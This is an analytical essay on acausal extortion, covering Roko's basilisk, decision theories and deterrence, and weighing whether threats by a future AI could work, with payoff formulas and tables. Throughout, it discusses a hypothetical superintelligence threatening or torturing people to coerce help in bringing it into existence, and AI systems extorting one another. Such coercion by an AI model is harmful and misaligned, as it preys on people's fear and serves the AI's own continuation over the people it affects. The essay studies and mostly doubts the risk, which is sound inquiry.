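# The Case That Acausal Extortion Is a Negligible Risk, and the Replies to It

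## What acausal extortion is and what it would need in order to work

Acausal extortion is a hypothetical kind of threat that works without any message or physical contact. The target concludes, by reasoning alone, that some distant or future agent would punish a refusal to do what it wants, and so gives in. The agent punishes refusals because it has concluded that targets who reason this way give in. The threat is called "acausal" because nothing travels from the agent to the target before the target decides.

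The idea comes from decision theory, the study of what makes a choice rational, and writers developed it mostly on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. Its best-known example is Roko's basilisk, a 2010 thought experiment in which a future superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than any human at nearly all thinking tasks) punishes people who knew it might exist and did too little to help. Most of the forum's users think no such threat can work on a person alive today, but they agree much less about whether one could work on an advanced AI system.

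### From an ordinary threat to an acausal one

*Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on how threats could lead to suffering on a very large scale, starts from a simple case. Two people own $10,000 each. One of them has a button that destroys all of the other's money, at a cost of $500 to whoever presses it, and demands $1,000 for leaving it alone. Four quantities describe the situation:

- B, the threatener's gain if the target complies: $1,000.
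- K, the threatener's cost of executing the threat, which means actually carrying out the punishment after a refusal: $500.
- c, the target's cost of complying: $1,000.
- H, the harm threatened: $10,000.

B and c match here only because the threatener demands money. If it demanded something else, its gain might be much larger or smaller than the target's loss.

"Extortion" needs a tight definition because much hard bargaining also involves one party making another worse off unless it gets its way. Stuart Armstrong, who wrote several of the early LessWrong posts on blackmail, gives one in *Extortion and trade negotiations*. He compares each outcome with a default, which is what would have happened if nobody had threatened anybody. Compliance must be the threatener's best outcome and leave the target worse off than the default. Executing the threat must leave both worse off than the default,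 and the threatener must prefer backing down to executing it. With the default set at zero, these conditions mean that B, c, K and H are all positive. The condition on K is easy to overlook, but it excludes agents that would profit from the punishment and so have reason to inflict it whatever the target did.

Even parties who know each other well can disagree about what the default is. In Armstrong's example, the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans took the default to be a Cuba without nuclear missiles, while the Soviets thought it obvious that a country could station missiles on an ally's territory. Agents who have never met have no shared history to help them identify a default, so the line between acausal extortion and an acausal bargain is, if anything, less clear.

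Once the target refuses, the owner of the button can either spend $500 for nothing or walk away. The threat is therefore worth heeding only if the target believes that the threatener has made a commitment, meaning that it has bound its later action. Armstrong's *The Blackmail Equation*, from March 2010, reports a model of this by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who founded LessWrong. A baron can reveal his affair with a countess. If he does, each of them loses 100 units of utility, and the hush money is worth 10. The baron has four tactics: keep quiet whatever she does, tell whatever she does, tell only if she pays, or tell only if she does not pay. For each one, he considers how she would respond if she knew he had adopted it. She would pay only against the last, which earns him 10, while the others earn him 0 or −100. So he adopts the last tactic, and she pays. The blackmail works in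 this model even though K, his loss from telling, is ten times B, the hush money, because he never has to carry out a threat that succeeds.

In the model, the countess has to treat the baron's tactic as a fact she cannot influence, and the baron has to know that she does. Two agents cannot both hold the baron's position over each other, and the model does not determine which of them holds it.

Armstrong then restates the conditions for two computer programs. The baron and the countess exchange source code, and each reads it to see what the other would do, so the baron no longer announces anything. Removing the exchange as well would leave each to infer the other's program. Scott Alexander, a blogger, describes something close to this in *The Hour I First Believed* (2018). Two players sit in separate rooms, each with a computer that runs a perfect simulation of the other's brain. They can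 use the simulations to find a deal that both would accept and keep, and then keep it, although no information ever leaves either room.

This is acausal trade, a mutually beneficial exchange between agents who only reason about each other. The players in Alexander's story know that somebody is in the other room, but LessWrong's *Acausal trade* doesn't assume even that. The agents may have no direct evidence that the other exists, in which case each has to estimate the probability, and one of them may live in the other's future. The article adds that the weaker agent must be able to do something the stronger one values enough to make the trade worthwhile. Acausal extortion has the same structure, with a threat in place of the offer. It also adds S, the resources the threatener uses to model the target well enough to know how it would respond, which barely figures in the case of the button.

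### How decision theories handle a predicted choice

Whether acausal extortion can influence a rational agent depends on how the agent treats predictions of its own choices. The standard test is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), an agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise.

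Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act whose physical effects are best. Nothing the agent does now can change what is already in the box, so CDT recommends taking both. The predictor foresees this, and the CDT agent usually leaves with $1,000. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act that would be the best news about the world. EDT recommends taking only the opaque box, because agents who do so receive $990,000 on average, while those who take both receive $11,000.

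Logical decision theories (a family that includes timeless, updateless and functional decision theory) also recommend taking one box, but for a different reason. An agent who follows one of these theories chooses as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts it. The predictor has an accurate model of that procedure, so the prediction matches the agent's choice without either causing the other, just as two working calculators give the same answer to a sum.

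Replacing the predictor with a copy of the agent produces the prisoner's dilemma against a twin. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, each twin gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect; a lone defector gets $1,001,000 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. Agents following CDT defect, because defecting brings an extra $1,000 whatever the twin does, and so they get $1,000 each. Agents following EDT or the logical theories cooperate. Both this dilemma and acausal extortion are Newcomb-like problems, meaning that another party's prediction of the chooser or similarity to the chooser affects the payoff.

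EDT and the logical theories recommend different responses to blackmail. Soares and Fallenstein's *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes an AI system that trades stocks. The system thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal at one of its companies, which would cost it $150 million. A researcher who knows whether there is a scandal, and who predicts the system well, resolves to send it a message asking for $100 million in either of two cases: there is no scandal and the system would pay, or there is a scandal and the system would not pay. The message explains all this.

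An EDT agent that receives the message treats refusing as evidence of a scandal and paying as evidence that there is none. It pays, because $100 million is less than the $150 million a scandal would cost. The researcher foresees this and writes whenever there is no scandal, which is 99.6% of the time. Assuming perfect prediction, an agent that pays loses $100.2 million on average. An agent that refuses gets the message only when there is a scandal, and loses $0.6 million on average. A CDT agent refuses, because paying has no effect on whether there is a scandal.

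*Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that a CDT agent is still vulnerable to ordinary blackmail, since it gives in once a threat is credible enough. It makes a poor threatener, however, because when the time comes to incur K, it sees no benefit in doing so. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that agents who follow functional decision theory resist extortion, but other decision theorists dispute this.

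### Roko's post and its reception

In July 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko noticed that the reasoning that lets two copies cooperate also seems to let one agent blackmail another across time. The Alignment Forum's article on the episode illustrates this with Alice and Bob, a program that will run after Alice's lifetime. Bob will produce things Alice likes if she has left it a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she has not. Because Alice knows Bob's source code exactly and is certain that Bob will someday exist, she has a reason to leave Bob the money even though it has not been built yet.

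We can treat this as Newcomb's problem, with Alice as the predictor and Bob as the one who chooses. By the time Bob runs, Alice has either left the money or kept it. If Bob follows CDT, he won't punish her for refusing, because punishing a decision she has already made wastes resources. Alice can read this in his code, so she keeps her money. If Bob follows a logical decision theory, he may have a reason to be a program that punishes, because Alice in effect has a copy of his program in her head, and what that program does about refusals affects what she leaves behind. The argument depends heavily on the stipulations that Alice knows Bob's code exactly, that she is certain he will exist, and (in Roko's observation as the article states it) that both are common knowledge.

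The threatener in Roko's post was the kind of AI that Yudkowsky hoped somebody would build, rather than a hostile machine. It would pursue humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition" (CEV), roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought about it for longer. Such an AI would prevent enormous amounts of suffering and death, so by its own values, the sooner it existed the better. Roko inferred that it might use threats to get built sooner, and wrote that it "may have precommitted to punish all potential donors" who knew about existential risks and gave less than their entire disposable income to reducing them. Roko added that people who had thought about this argument would be particularly exposed, since they could better simulate the AI's reasoning.

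Roko meant the basilisk as a reason not to build an AI of that design, but popular retellings usually present it as a reason to help build the AI, a sort of Pascal's wager. When a commenter objected that threats of torture were more likely to bring a mob to the gates of Yudkowsky's institute than to increase donations, Roko replied, "I am on the side of the mob with pitchforks," and proposed replacing CEV with something that could not use negative incentives on people working to reduce the risks. Rob Bensinger quotes the exchange in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* (2015).

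The post also gave advice to donors. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, which is hostile but gives the fullest account of this point, says Roko suggested buying a lottery ticket with a firm resolution to donate any winnings, on the theory that some version of the buyer wins in another branch of the quantum multiverse. Most later versions of the thought experiment replace the benevolent AI with a misaligned one that simply wants to exist.

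Yudkowsky answered with an angry comment, deleted the post and its discussion within about four hours, and banned the topic from the site for roughly five years. Because he also told readers not to think about distant blackmailers in detail, outsiders concluded that he and his users believed the argument. He later wrote that he had thought Roko's scenario obviously wrong, because no AI built on CEV would ever torture people for having heard of the idea, and that he had been shocked that somebody would publish an idea they believed to be harmful. After the ban lapsed, Bensinger disputed the outsiders' conclusion, writing that commenters had promptly rejected the argument and that the sites describing it as a fundraising device never cite anyone who used it as one. The Alignment Forum article agrees, but notes that the ban made good information hard to collect. Commenters seem to have mostly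 rejected the argument, though RationalWiki reports that some were frightened by having read the post, and the idea has since made a number of people seriously anxious.

### The chain of conditions and the target's rule

Roko's case and the story of Alice and Bob share a structure. For a threat of this kind to work, all of the following have to hold:

1. The threatener exists, or will exist.
2. It models the target closely enough to know how the target would respond to the prospect of punishment, at a cost of S.
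3. It wants something that the target is able to supply, so that B is more than zero.
4. It gains by executing. Being an agent that pays K after a refusal has to bring in enough extra compliance to be worthwhile.
5. The target can tell all of this. In particular, it can tell a threatener that would execute from one that is bluffing, which means letting the target expect punishment while never intending to pay for it.
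6. The target gives way.

In ordinary extortion, a letter shows the target that the extortionist exists and what the demand is. It may include a photograph or a severed finger to show that the threat is serious. In acausal extortion there is no letter, so the target has to infer all of this.

The later conditions also depend on one another. The threatener gains by carrying out its threat only if targets can tell that it would and comply for that reason, and targets have a reason to comply only if the threatener would carry it out. A world in which nobody complies and nobody punishes is self-consistent, and so, at least on paper, is a world in which the threats work. The chain of conditions describes the threats that a competent agent would have a reason to make, so a threatener that has misjudged its targets could still punish them.

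The target does not need certainty about any of these things in order to face a decision. Let p be the chance that it suffers the punishment after refusing, and q the chance that it suffers the punishment after complying. Refusing then has an expected cost of p × H. Complying costs c for certain, plus q × H. Complying is the cheaper option only if c + qH is less than pH, so the target should comply only if

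(p − q) × H > c.

In the first example, paying makes sense for the target, who has $10,000, only if it lowers the chance of losing everything by more than ten percentage points. Suppose the button's owner is erratic and would press it 90% of the time after a refusal and 85% of the time after a payment. The target should then keep the $1,000, even though ruin is very likely either way, because paying lowers the risk by only five points.

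Compliance with one threatener might provoke another that wants the opposite, the target might misread the demand, or the threatener might misjudge what the target did. Each of these possibilities raises q and narrows the gap between p and q. The probability p is at most the chance that the threatener exists, models this particular target, wants this particular thing, and actually spends K after a refusal. If each of those had one chance in ten, given the ones before it, p would be at most one in ten thousand.

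The cost c also includes more than the sum demanded. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that giving in encourages others to make threats, so a demand for $10,000 may cost the target much more than $10,000.

Decision theories disagree about how to calculate p and q. A CDT target counts only the physical effects of its act. Bob can later find evidence that Alice refused, so even a CDT Alice may have a reason to pay. But if the threatener is in a region of the universe that no signal can reach, and threatens to harm things the target cares about there, the target cannot affect what the threatener does. Then p equals q, and CDT never recommends compliance. An EDT target uses ordinary conditional probabilities, so any correlation between its act and the punishment counts, which is what harmed the stock-trading system. A logical decision theorist counts the correlation only if it runs through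 the decision procedure itself.

The inequality assumes that the threat already exists, but under the logical theories the target's policy may also affect whether it is threatened at all. A target with a refusal policy, a settled disposition not to comply with extortion whatever the threat, may never have faced one. An agent that chooses among policies will weigh this before comparing p with q.

Much of the unease about the subject comes from the size of H. If the threatened harm is a million times worse than compliance, a gap of slightly more than one in a million between p and q satisfies the inequality. A sceptic therefore has to argue that the gap is even smaller, that it is zero or negative, or that chances so small and speculative should not govern anyone's decisions.

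### Three claims about the risk

People who call acausal extortion negligible may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

The most modest claim is that people alive today are safe. Raymond Arnold, a LessWrong moderator, defends it in *Worrying less about acausal extortion* (2023), which he wrote for the distressed newcomers who arrive there about once a month. He writes that acausal extortion "really just doesn't work on humans", largely because a person vaguely imagining a future AI is nowhere near simulating one. A few people reject even this claim. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* (2026) grants that Roko's original AI is unlikely to exist, but finds the usual reassurances inconclusive when the threatener is a misaligned AI.

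A bolder claim is that advanced AI systems will also be safe from extortion and will not extort one another. Arnold's reasons do not support this claim, because they rest on human ignorance and other human limitations, and so do not apply to agents that can model each other in detail. In a comment on the same post, Wei Dai, the cryptographer who devised updateless decision theory, agreed that extortion between humans and AIs probably does not work, but said he was "pretty worried about what happens after AI is developed". He thought it made little difference whether the AI was aligned with human values.

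The remaining claim is that the subject deserves no research. This would follow if the first two claims were known to be true, but the second is still a conjecture about how minds that do not yet exist will reason. Even the theory of ordinary threats has large gaps. *Factors of extortion scenarios* treats it as an open question whether better mutual prediction helps the threatener or the target. Someone could also believe that the danger is real and still want less public work on it. When Yudkowsky explained in 2014 why he thought the basilisk fails, he said he did so reluctantly, because someone who knew which obstacle kept it from working might find a way to remove that obstacle.

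## The argument that no human knows enough to be extorted

Yudkowsky argued in 2014 that the basilisk fails because no human can tell whether a superintelligence is bluffing. A threatener does best when its targets believe in the punishment and comply, and it never has to spend resources on punishing anyone. It therefore has a reason to carry out the punishment only if its targets can tell whether it really would. Raymond Arnold still thought this a fairly good explanation nine years later and quoted it at length in *Worrying less about acausal extortion*.

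### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky starts with the obstacle that protected Alice from a CDT Bob, which is that Bob would not waste resources punishing a past decision. He does not treat it as decisive, because most objections to CDT's advice to defect in a prisoner's dilemma also apply to this argument.

He then asks what the two parties would need to know about each other if some other decision theory did give the threatener a motive. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player does best when the other cooperates, expecting cooperation in return, but gets none. A player who foresees this will cooperate only if she knows enough about the other to rule out cheating. On Yudkowsky's theory, ruling it out takes a lot of knowledge, even when both players want the deal to work.

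In extortion, the equivalent of cheating is to punish nobody. The rest of the argument goes like this:

1. A threatener would rather have people's compliance for nothing than have the same compliance and also pay K whenever somebody refuses.
2. It will therefore execute only if being an agent that executes makes targets more likely to comply, which requires targets who can detect a bluff.
3. To detect a bluff, a target needs a model of the threatener good enough to show what it would do after a refusal.
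4. No human has such a model of a superintelligence. Yudkowsky wrote that "literally nobody on Earth", himself included, knew enough to get blackmailed this way even on purpose.

A superintelligence would presumably know how little people can work out about it, so it would either bluff or leave them alone. Either way, they would have no reason to comply.

Yudkowsky allows that two AI agents with very detailed knowledge of each other might get past this obstacle in a prisoner's dilemma. But there both sides want to check on each other, whereas the target of a threat is better off unable to check. He asks why anyone would go to such trouble to give a blackmailer a reason to carry out its threats. He also says he is withholding further obstacles in case this argument has a flaw. Nobody else can evaluate those, so the published argument must be judged without them.

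Arnold makes the same point by taking the joke term "galaxy-brained" literally, to mean having the energy of 100 billion stars to spend on computation. He isn't sure that making a specific, conditional deal with an imagined AI would take that much, but he would want "at least a planet-sized brain" before trying to make one with an AI that might blackmail him. He thinks that by then he would probably also know how to make useful deals with agents that don't extort anyone.

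The argument came up again when Horosphere, a LessWrong user who fears the basilisk, asked the site for one clear reason not to, a few months before publishing *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* in April 2026. As a rough test of whether a person knows enough to be at risk, one respondent asked whether their thinking had involved anything like mathematics, or working through a particular AI design, that showed how the AI models the person's model of the AI. The respondent wrote that someone who has only philosophized loosely is nowhere close, and that the AI would know this. The respondent also quoted Nate Soares as flatly agreeing that a superintelligence could push the relevant probability below one in 10^24. Horosphere answered that high fidelity might not be necessary.

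### When executing beats bluffing

A reader of *Worrying less about acausal extortion* asked why the AI could not simply reason that torture makes compliance slightly more likely, and that a slight increase is worth the resources. Whether it could depends on the sizes involved. Let r1 be the chance that a target complies if the threatener would really execute, and r0 the chance that it complies if the threatener is bluffing. As before, B is the gain from compliance and K the cost of executing. On average, a threatener that executes gets

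r1 × B − (1 − r1) × K,

and one that bluffs gets

r0 × B.

Executing is therefore better only if

(r1 − r0) × B > (1 − r1) × K.

The resources needed to model the target, S, cancel out if both kinds of threatener spend them. If a bluffer can use a model that needs fewer resources, bluffing looks even better.

Suppose that B is 100, K is 10, and 30% of targets comply whether or not the threat is real, so that r1 and r0 are both 0.3. Bluffing brings in 30. Executing brings in the same 30 but loses 7 on punishing the targets who refuse, so the threatener does better to bluff. If r1 stayed at 0.3, executing would break even only if r0 fell to 0.23, a gap of 0.07.

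If K falls and everything else stays the same, the loss shrinks, and so does the gap that would make up for it:

| Cost of executing (K) | Loss from executing if targets cannot tell | Break-even gap (r1 − r0) | Lowest r1 at which executing could ever pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 0.07 | 9.1% |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.007 | 1.0% |
| 0.01 | 0.007 | 0.00007 | 0.01% |

In the last column, r1 is no longer fixed at 0.3, and r0 is zero because targets are assumed to detect every bluff. Executing threats is then worthwhile only if r1 is greater than K / (B + K). This means more than one target in eleven has to give in if K is 10, but only about one in ten thousand if K is 0.01.

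In Newcomb's problem, a predictor barely better than chance is also enough to change what EDT recommends. An agent who leaves the transparent box gives up $1,000 for a better chance at $1,000,000, and EDT recommends this as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. In the basilisk story, where the human is the predictor, even a very poor predictor would be enough if the AI gives up little enough by punishing, relative to what it gains from compliance.

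This is a problem for Arnold's version of the argument. People cannot come close to simulating a superintelligence, so their models of it are bad, but a bad model could still be right slightly more often than chance. When K is very small, the sceptic has to make the stronger claim that human guesses about this matter contain no information, or so little that even a tiny K outweighs it.

There is a fair case for that stronger claim. An AI that would carry out its threat and one that is bluffing could have the same goals, intelligence and interest in being feared. They differ in what they would do after a refusal, which people today cannot observe. The target of an ordinary kidnapper can ask what happened to earlier victims, and a gang that never carries out its threats gets a reputation for it, but a future AI has no such record. It might want to prove that it means what it threatens, but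 it cannot show people anything before it exists, and a bluffer would want to give the same impression.

The condition also shows why being frightened does not make a person a better target for a real threat. Suppose someone complies with probability g if they conclude that the threatener would execute, and otherwise refuses. Let a be the chance that they reach this conclusion when it is true, and b the chance that they reach it when the threatener is bluffing. Then r1 is a × g and r0 is b × g, so the gap is (a − b) × g. Fear raises g, but if a and b are equal, the gap is zero however large g is, and the threatener can gain whatever the fear produces without punishing anyone. If a is 0.501, b is 0.5 and g is 0.6, the gap is 0.0006, which is far too small to justify executing when K is 10 but more than enough when K is 0.01.

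People who worry about the basilisk often fear that they have already thought about it too much. One commenter on Arnold's post had been anxious for about ten months and still could not tell whether they had thought about it in too much detail. But months of worry mostly add to g, and there is little reason to think that dread improves a relative to b, which is what would matter.

### How a target could know that the threatener exists

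A target who cannot see through a bluff may also lack more basic knowledge. In an earlier LessWrong discussion, *Is acausal extortion possible*, a commenter called the barriers to knowledge "severe". The commenter wrote that we do not know that other possible worlds exist, let alone what is happening in them. Anyone who gives in to such a threat, the commenter concluded, only shows the power of the human imagination.

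The person who had asked the question replied that they found two theories fairly convincing: the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which different outcomes of a quantum event happen in different branches of reality, and modal realism, on which every possible world is as real as ours. If modal realism is right, every possible kind of threatener certainly exists somewhere. That includes threateners with opposite demands, so the target has to know how common each kind is. Horosphere accepts that these proportions matter and that no single possible world is enough to base a decision on.

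Some versions of the story try to supply the missing knowledge with simulations. A distant superintelligence runs a trillion copies of an AI on Earth, and the AI on Earth reasons that it is probably one of the copies and should do what the simulator wants. But it would still need to know what the simulator wants. Another LessWrong commenter pointed out that the original on Earth cannot receive any signal from the simulator, so an exact copy cannot have received one either. If a copy did receive a signal, it would know that it was in a simulation and would be facing an ordinary threat from whoever ran it.

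A future AI on Earth is a better candidate. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* stresses that such a threatener could arise on the same planet as its targets, perhaps within a few decades, and that ordinary cause and effect would connect it to them. Its wishes may also be partly predictable. When a respondent to the earlier question objected that nobody can know what a superintelligence would want, Horosphere compared the problem to chess. Nobody can predict the exact moves of the best chess programs, but anyone who knows the rules can predict that they will usually give up a pawn before a queen. Similarly, an AI with almost any goal would probably rather exist than not.

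The respondent answered that we have a good theory of chess and much experience with it, but nothing comparable for how a superintelligence would handle acausal threats. Horosphere's comparison seems reasonable for the AI's wish to exist. However, it doesn't show whether the AI would bluff, because an AI that carries out its threats and one that bluffs would both want to exist.

### The reply that a simple model is enough

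Horosphere's main reply to Yudkowsky is that the target needs to understand only the small part of the threatener's mind that bears on whether it would punish anyone. Horosphere reduces that part to a short argument. If people expect an AI to punish those who did not help create it, some of them will help. An AI that punishes for this reason will therefore exist in more possible worlds than one that does not, so an AI that wants to exist should punish. A person can follow this argument, and if the AI decides by the same reasoning, the person has already modelled the part of its mind that is relevant to the threat.

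Horosphere had made a related point in the earlier thread, recalling Yudkowsky's suggestion that it could be rational to cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with an AI from another universe that cares only about paperclips. If cooperation requires so little knowledge of the other agent, extortion may not require more.

LessWrong readers did not receive the April 2026 post *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* well, and a listing on the site shows it at −8 points. One commenter had trouble following its claims and thought it was about arguments rather than reality. Another called preoccupation with the basilisk a bad use of time for anyone but a professional decision theorist, but thought the scenario might stimulate progress on some abstract problems.

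A low score is weak evidence against an argument, and Andrew Critch, who is not worried about the basilisk at all, supports part of this one. Critch is a researcher who has proved theorems about the feasibility of acausal trade. In *Acausal normalcy* (2023), he argues that agents would mostly not need to simulate one another. If A simulates B, who is simulating A, the simulations nest without end. Agents can avoid this by writing arguments about each other, which also takes far less computation. Arnold quotes this passage at length, even though his own reassurance relies on how hard it is to simulate an AI.

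One of Critch's examples is a result in logic called Payor's lemma. Let x be the statement that two agents keep some bargain, and read □x as "it is provable that x". The proof takes six lines:

1. □(□x → x) → x. This is the assumption: the agents will keep the bargain if they can prove that a proof of their keeping it would lead them to keep it.
2. x → (□x → x). This is true of any statement.
3. □x → □(□x → x). If x is provable, then so is anything that follows from it, including the right-hand side of line 2.
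4. □x → x, from lines 3 and 1.
5. □(□x → x), because line 4 is now proved.
6. x, from lines 5 and 1.

Neither agent has simulated the other, and a person can check the whole proof in a few minutes. Some kinds of acausal reasoning therefore do not require Arnold's planet-sized brain.

But the proof depends entirely on its first line, which is a claim about how the two agents are built. Two programs that can read each other's code can check that claim, whereas a person thinking about a future AI cannot. If x is "the AI punishes people who refuse, and people comply", the first line assumes that the AI would follow through, which is what a bluffer would want people to assume.

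Critch does not think his point about short arguments makes acausal reasoning dangerous. He believes that no powerful information hazards about acausal trade survive clear and careful reasoning, mainly because he expects agents to be dealing with a society of other agents that has its own norms, rather than with a single blackmailer.

### Whether the threatener can think the argument through and not act on it

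The simple-model reply works only if understanding the short argument commits the AI to acting on it. People can understand an argument without acting on it, as most readers of Roko's post did. Horosphere thinks whether an AI could do the same depends on the AI's decision theory.

Horosphere grants that the AI probably could under EDT. It could set aside a closed-off part of its mind, like a virtual machine, and work through the argument there. Having the thought would be evidence that people in the past had it too. The AI could then ignore the conclusion and punish nobody.

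In terms of the condition for executing, the AI gets the good news from thinking the argument through and need not give up K for it. Punishing would then have value to an EDT agent only if it were further evidence of compliance. It might be, if the AIs that follow through tend to exist in worlds where people are also more inclined to give in. But an AI that has already checked its records knows who helped, and punishing those who did not gives it no new evidence about what they did. For punishing to have value, the AI would have to care about people whose choices it cannot observe.

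An EDT target has a similar problem. If she finds the argument convincing, she may take that as evidence that the AI will too, which makes her more exposed to the reply than a logical decision theorist would be. But her conviction is mainly evidence about what the AI will think, not about whether it will punish her. As long as the AI can find the argument convincing without acting on it, her own reaction is only weak evidence about her chances of being punished.

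Horosphere believes logical decision theories close this gap. On these theories, the same reasoning determines both what the person thinks is rational for the AI and what is actually rational for it. If the AI could validly set the conclusion aside, the person was wrong to find the argument sound.

That last step seems correct, but it helps the sceptic. People often find unsound arguments convincing, and a person who has made such a mistake is not running the AI's decision procedure. Someone who estimates 4,012 × 25 as "about 100,000" has done part of what a calculator does and is roughly right. But they would give the same estimate for 4,013 × 25, so their answer does not depend on the last digits of the calculator's. The person's short argument approximates the AI's reasoning in much the same way. It explains why an AI might want people to fear punishment, but a bluffing AI would want that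 too. The AI can take one more step and ask whether anyone would have behaved differently if it were an agent that doesn't carry out punishments.

The person can take that step too. If she concludes that nobody could have told whether the AI would carry out the punishment, she should expect it to bluff, and she has no reason to comply. If she doesn't take the step, her belief in the punishment will be the same whether or not the AI would carry it out. In both cases, r1 equals r0.

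The reply would succeed if people's reasoning really tracked what the AI would do, because carrying out the threat could then benefit the AI, and people would be right to expect it. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* acknowledges that "yes, it would punish" and "no, it would not" might both be self-confirming answers. It favors "yes" because many people are deeply disturbed by the idea and some of them seem likely to act on it. But this is evidence about g, the effect of fear on people who believe the threat, and an AI can exploit that fear by bluffing.

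A commenter on the post suggested making the dispute more exact by writing out, at least in pseudocode, a utility-maximizing agent that reasons its way into believing it could be acausally blackmailed, and then examining each step. For example, if the blackmailer is in another world, is the agent entitled to believe that world exists in all its detail, and to give it enough weight to change a decision here? Horosphere's reasons for not having worked through particular cases were that the proportions of different possible worlds matter, so no single case would settle what to do, and that going further might mean becoming "more deeply entangled".

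## The argument that carrying out the threat does not pay

Even if targets could see through a bluff, the threatener would still need a reason to punish those who refuse. By then the target has made its choice, and punishment uses resources without changing it. Commenters raised this objection to Roko's post in 2010. *Roko's basilisk* quotes Yudkowsky, who later called it "the most blatant obstacle" to the idea.

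### Punishment comes too late

Once a target has refused, a CDT threatener has no reason to carry out the threat. Like Bob in the story of Alice, a CDT owner of the button would walk away.

Philosophers encountered the same problem in nuclear deterrence. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, Kavka (1978) described a superpower that can prevent a nuclear attack only by threatening to retaliate, and that expects the threat to work if it really intends to carry it out. In *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, Kroon (1996) set out the standard objection that retaliating would serve no useful purpose, because deterrence would already have failed.

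Reputation can give a threatener a reason to carry out a threat. The philosopher David Lewis noted in *Devil's Bargains* that someone who stakes their reputation on a threat may find it useful to carry it out when the time comes. Tobias Baumann's essay *Factors of extortion scenarios* adds that following through makes a threatener's later threats more credible. But Baumann expects the damage to the threatener's standing to outweigh this benefit in most cases, because other agents become less cooperative and the victim will not trade with the threatener again.

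A superintelligence that punishes people for not having helped to build it gains little from a reputation for carrying out threats, because it already exists and nobody will again choose whether to create it.

### Agents that would punish anyway

An agent can get around the objection by binding itself early enough. Suppose the button's owner can install a device that presses the button automatically after a refusal, and can show it to the target before demanding money. Installing the device can cause the target to pay, so even CDT recommends it if payment is likely enough. But this works only on targets who have not yet decided when the agent binds itself. A CDT system switched on in 2040 may have a reason to bind itself to influence anyone who studies its code afterwards, but not to influence people who made up their minds in 2026.

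A logical decision theorist does not need the device, because a target that models the theorist well has already worked out how it responds to refusals. When it later faces a refusal, it chooses the response that is best everywhere its decision procedure runs, including in the target's reasoning. If punishing refusals makes enough targets comply, the theorist can gain more from them than it loses by punishing the rest.

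The threatener also needs a reason to carry out the threat once it knows that this particular target has refused. If it considered only what to do next, carrying out the threat could no longer gain the compliance it wanted. Under updateless decision theory, it follows the policy that looked best before it learned of the refusal, so it still counts the other targets, or the other possible worlds, in which the threat worked.

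The philosopher David Gauthier, who had defended the rationality of deterrent threats, came to think that threats differ from promises on this point. In *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994), he considers neighbours who help each other with the harvest. If you help me because I promised to help you in return, I have already benefited from the promise by the time I have to keep it. A threatener has to carry out a threat only when it has failed, and by then knows that making it was a mistake. Gauthier concludes that carrying out a single failed threat is normally irrational.

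Gauthier makes an exception for threats that belong to a policy. A firm that retaliates whenever a competitor cuts prices may lose money on one retaliation and still be better off than if it had never adopted the policy. If the button's owner threatens ten people and six pay, the owner takes in $6,000 and spends $2,000 on punishing the other four, for a profit of $4,000. If nobody pays, punishing anyone leaves the owner worse off than having had no policy, and on Gauthier's account would be irrational. He also rules out "apocalyptic" threats, where the threatener would lose more by carrying out the threat than the whole policy could be expected to gain.

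On this account, an AI could rationally punish people who had refused to donate if it owed its existence partly to frightened donors, but not if it found that the threat had led nobody to donate. An updateless AI might punish even then, because it would also consider possible worlds in which people had given in.

Other philosophers think Gauthier's exception is too generous. Lewis rejected the key step in Gauthier's earlier defence of deterrence, and Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, argues that it can be rational to acquire a disposition but irrational to act on it. In one of his examples, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drag that makes him temporarily insane, so that threatening him becomes pointless. Taking the drug is rational, but while it lasts he burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve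 them. Parfit thinks it makes no sense to call that rational as well.

This dispute matters less to the target than it might seem. Parfit's view allows a self-interested agent to turn itself into one that fulfils its threats, and such an agent will punish refusals whether or not doing so is rational. Parfit thought that a person might need drugs or hypnosis to acquire such a disposition, but a computer program might only need to edit its own code.

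Acausal reasoning can also count against making threats. Baumann points out that an agent's decision to extort may be correlated with the decisions of similar agents, in which case extorting others makes the agent more likely to be extorted itself. An updateless agent might refuse to extort anyone, even when it would profit, reasoning that before it knew its position it was as likely to be the target as the threatener. This reasoning requires a strong correlation between the agents' decisions, and an unusual threatener's decisions may not be strongly correlated with anyone else's.

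### How accurate the threatener has to be

For an agent that is willing to execute, what matters is whether a policy of making threats pays. Suppose that a committed threatener models its potential targets, threatens only those it predicts will comply, and is right about a share a of them. Each threat costs S in modelling. It brings in B if the target complies and costs K if the target refuses, so on average the policy is profitable if

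a × B > (1 − a) × K + S,

or equivalently

a > (K + S) / (B + K).

The resources used for modelling, S, cancelled out in the comparison between carrying out a threat and bluffing, because both kinds of threatener could use them. Here the alternative is to threaten nobody, so S has to be included.

With the figures from Baumann's example, and if modelling costs nothing, the threatener breaks even when it judges one target in three correctly. If modelling costs $300 per threat, it has to judge about 53% of targets correctly to break even.

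| Situation | B | K | S | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The button, with free modelling | $1,000 | $500 | $0 | 33% |
| The button, with costly modelling | $1,000 | $500 | $300 | 53% |
| The same, but the target can retaliate | $1,000 | $2,500 | $300 | 80% |
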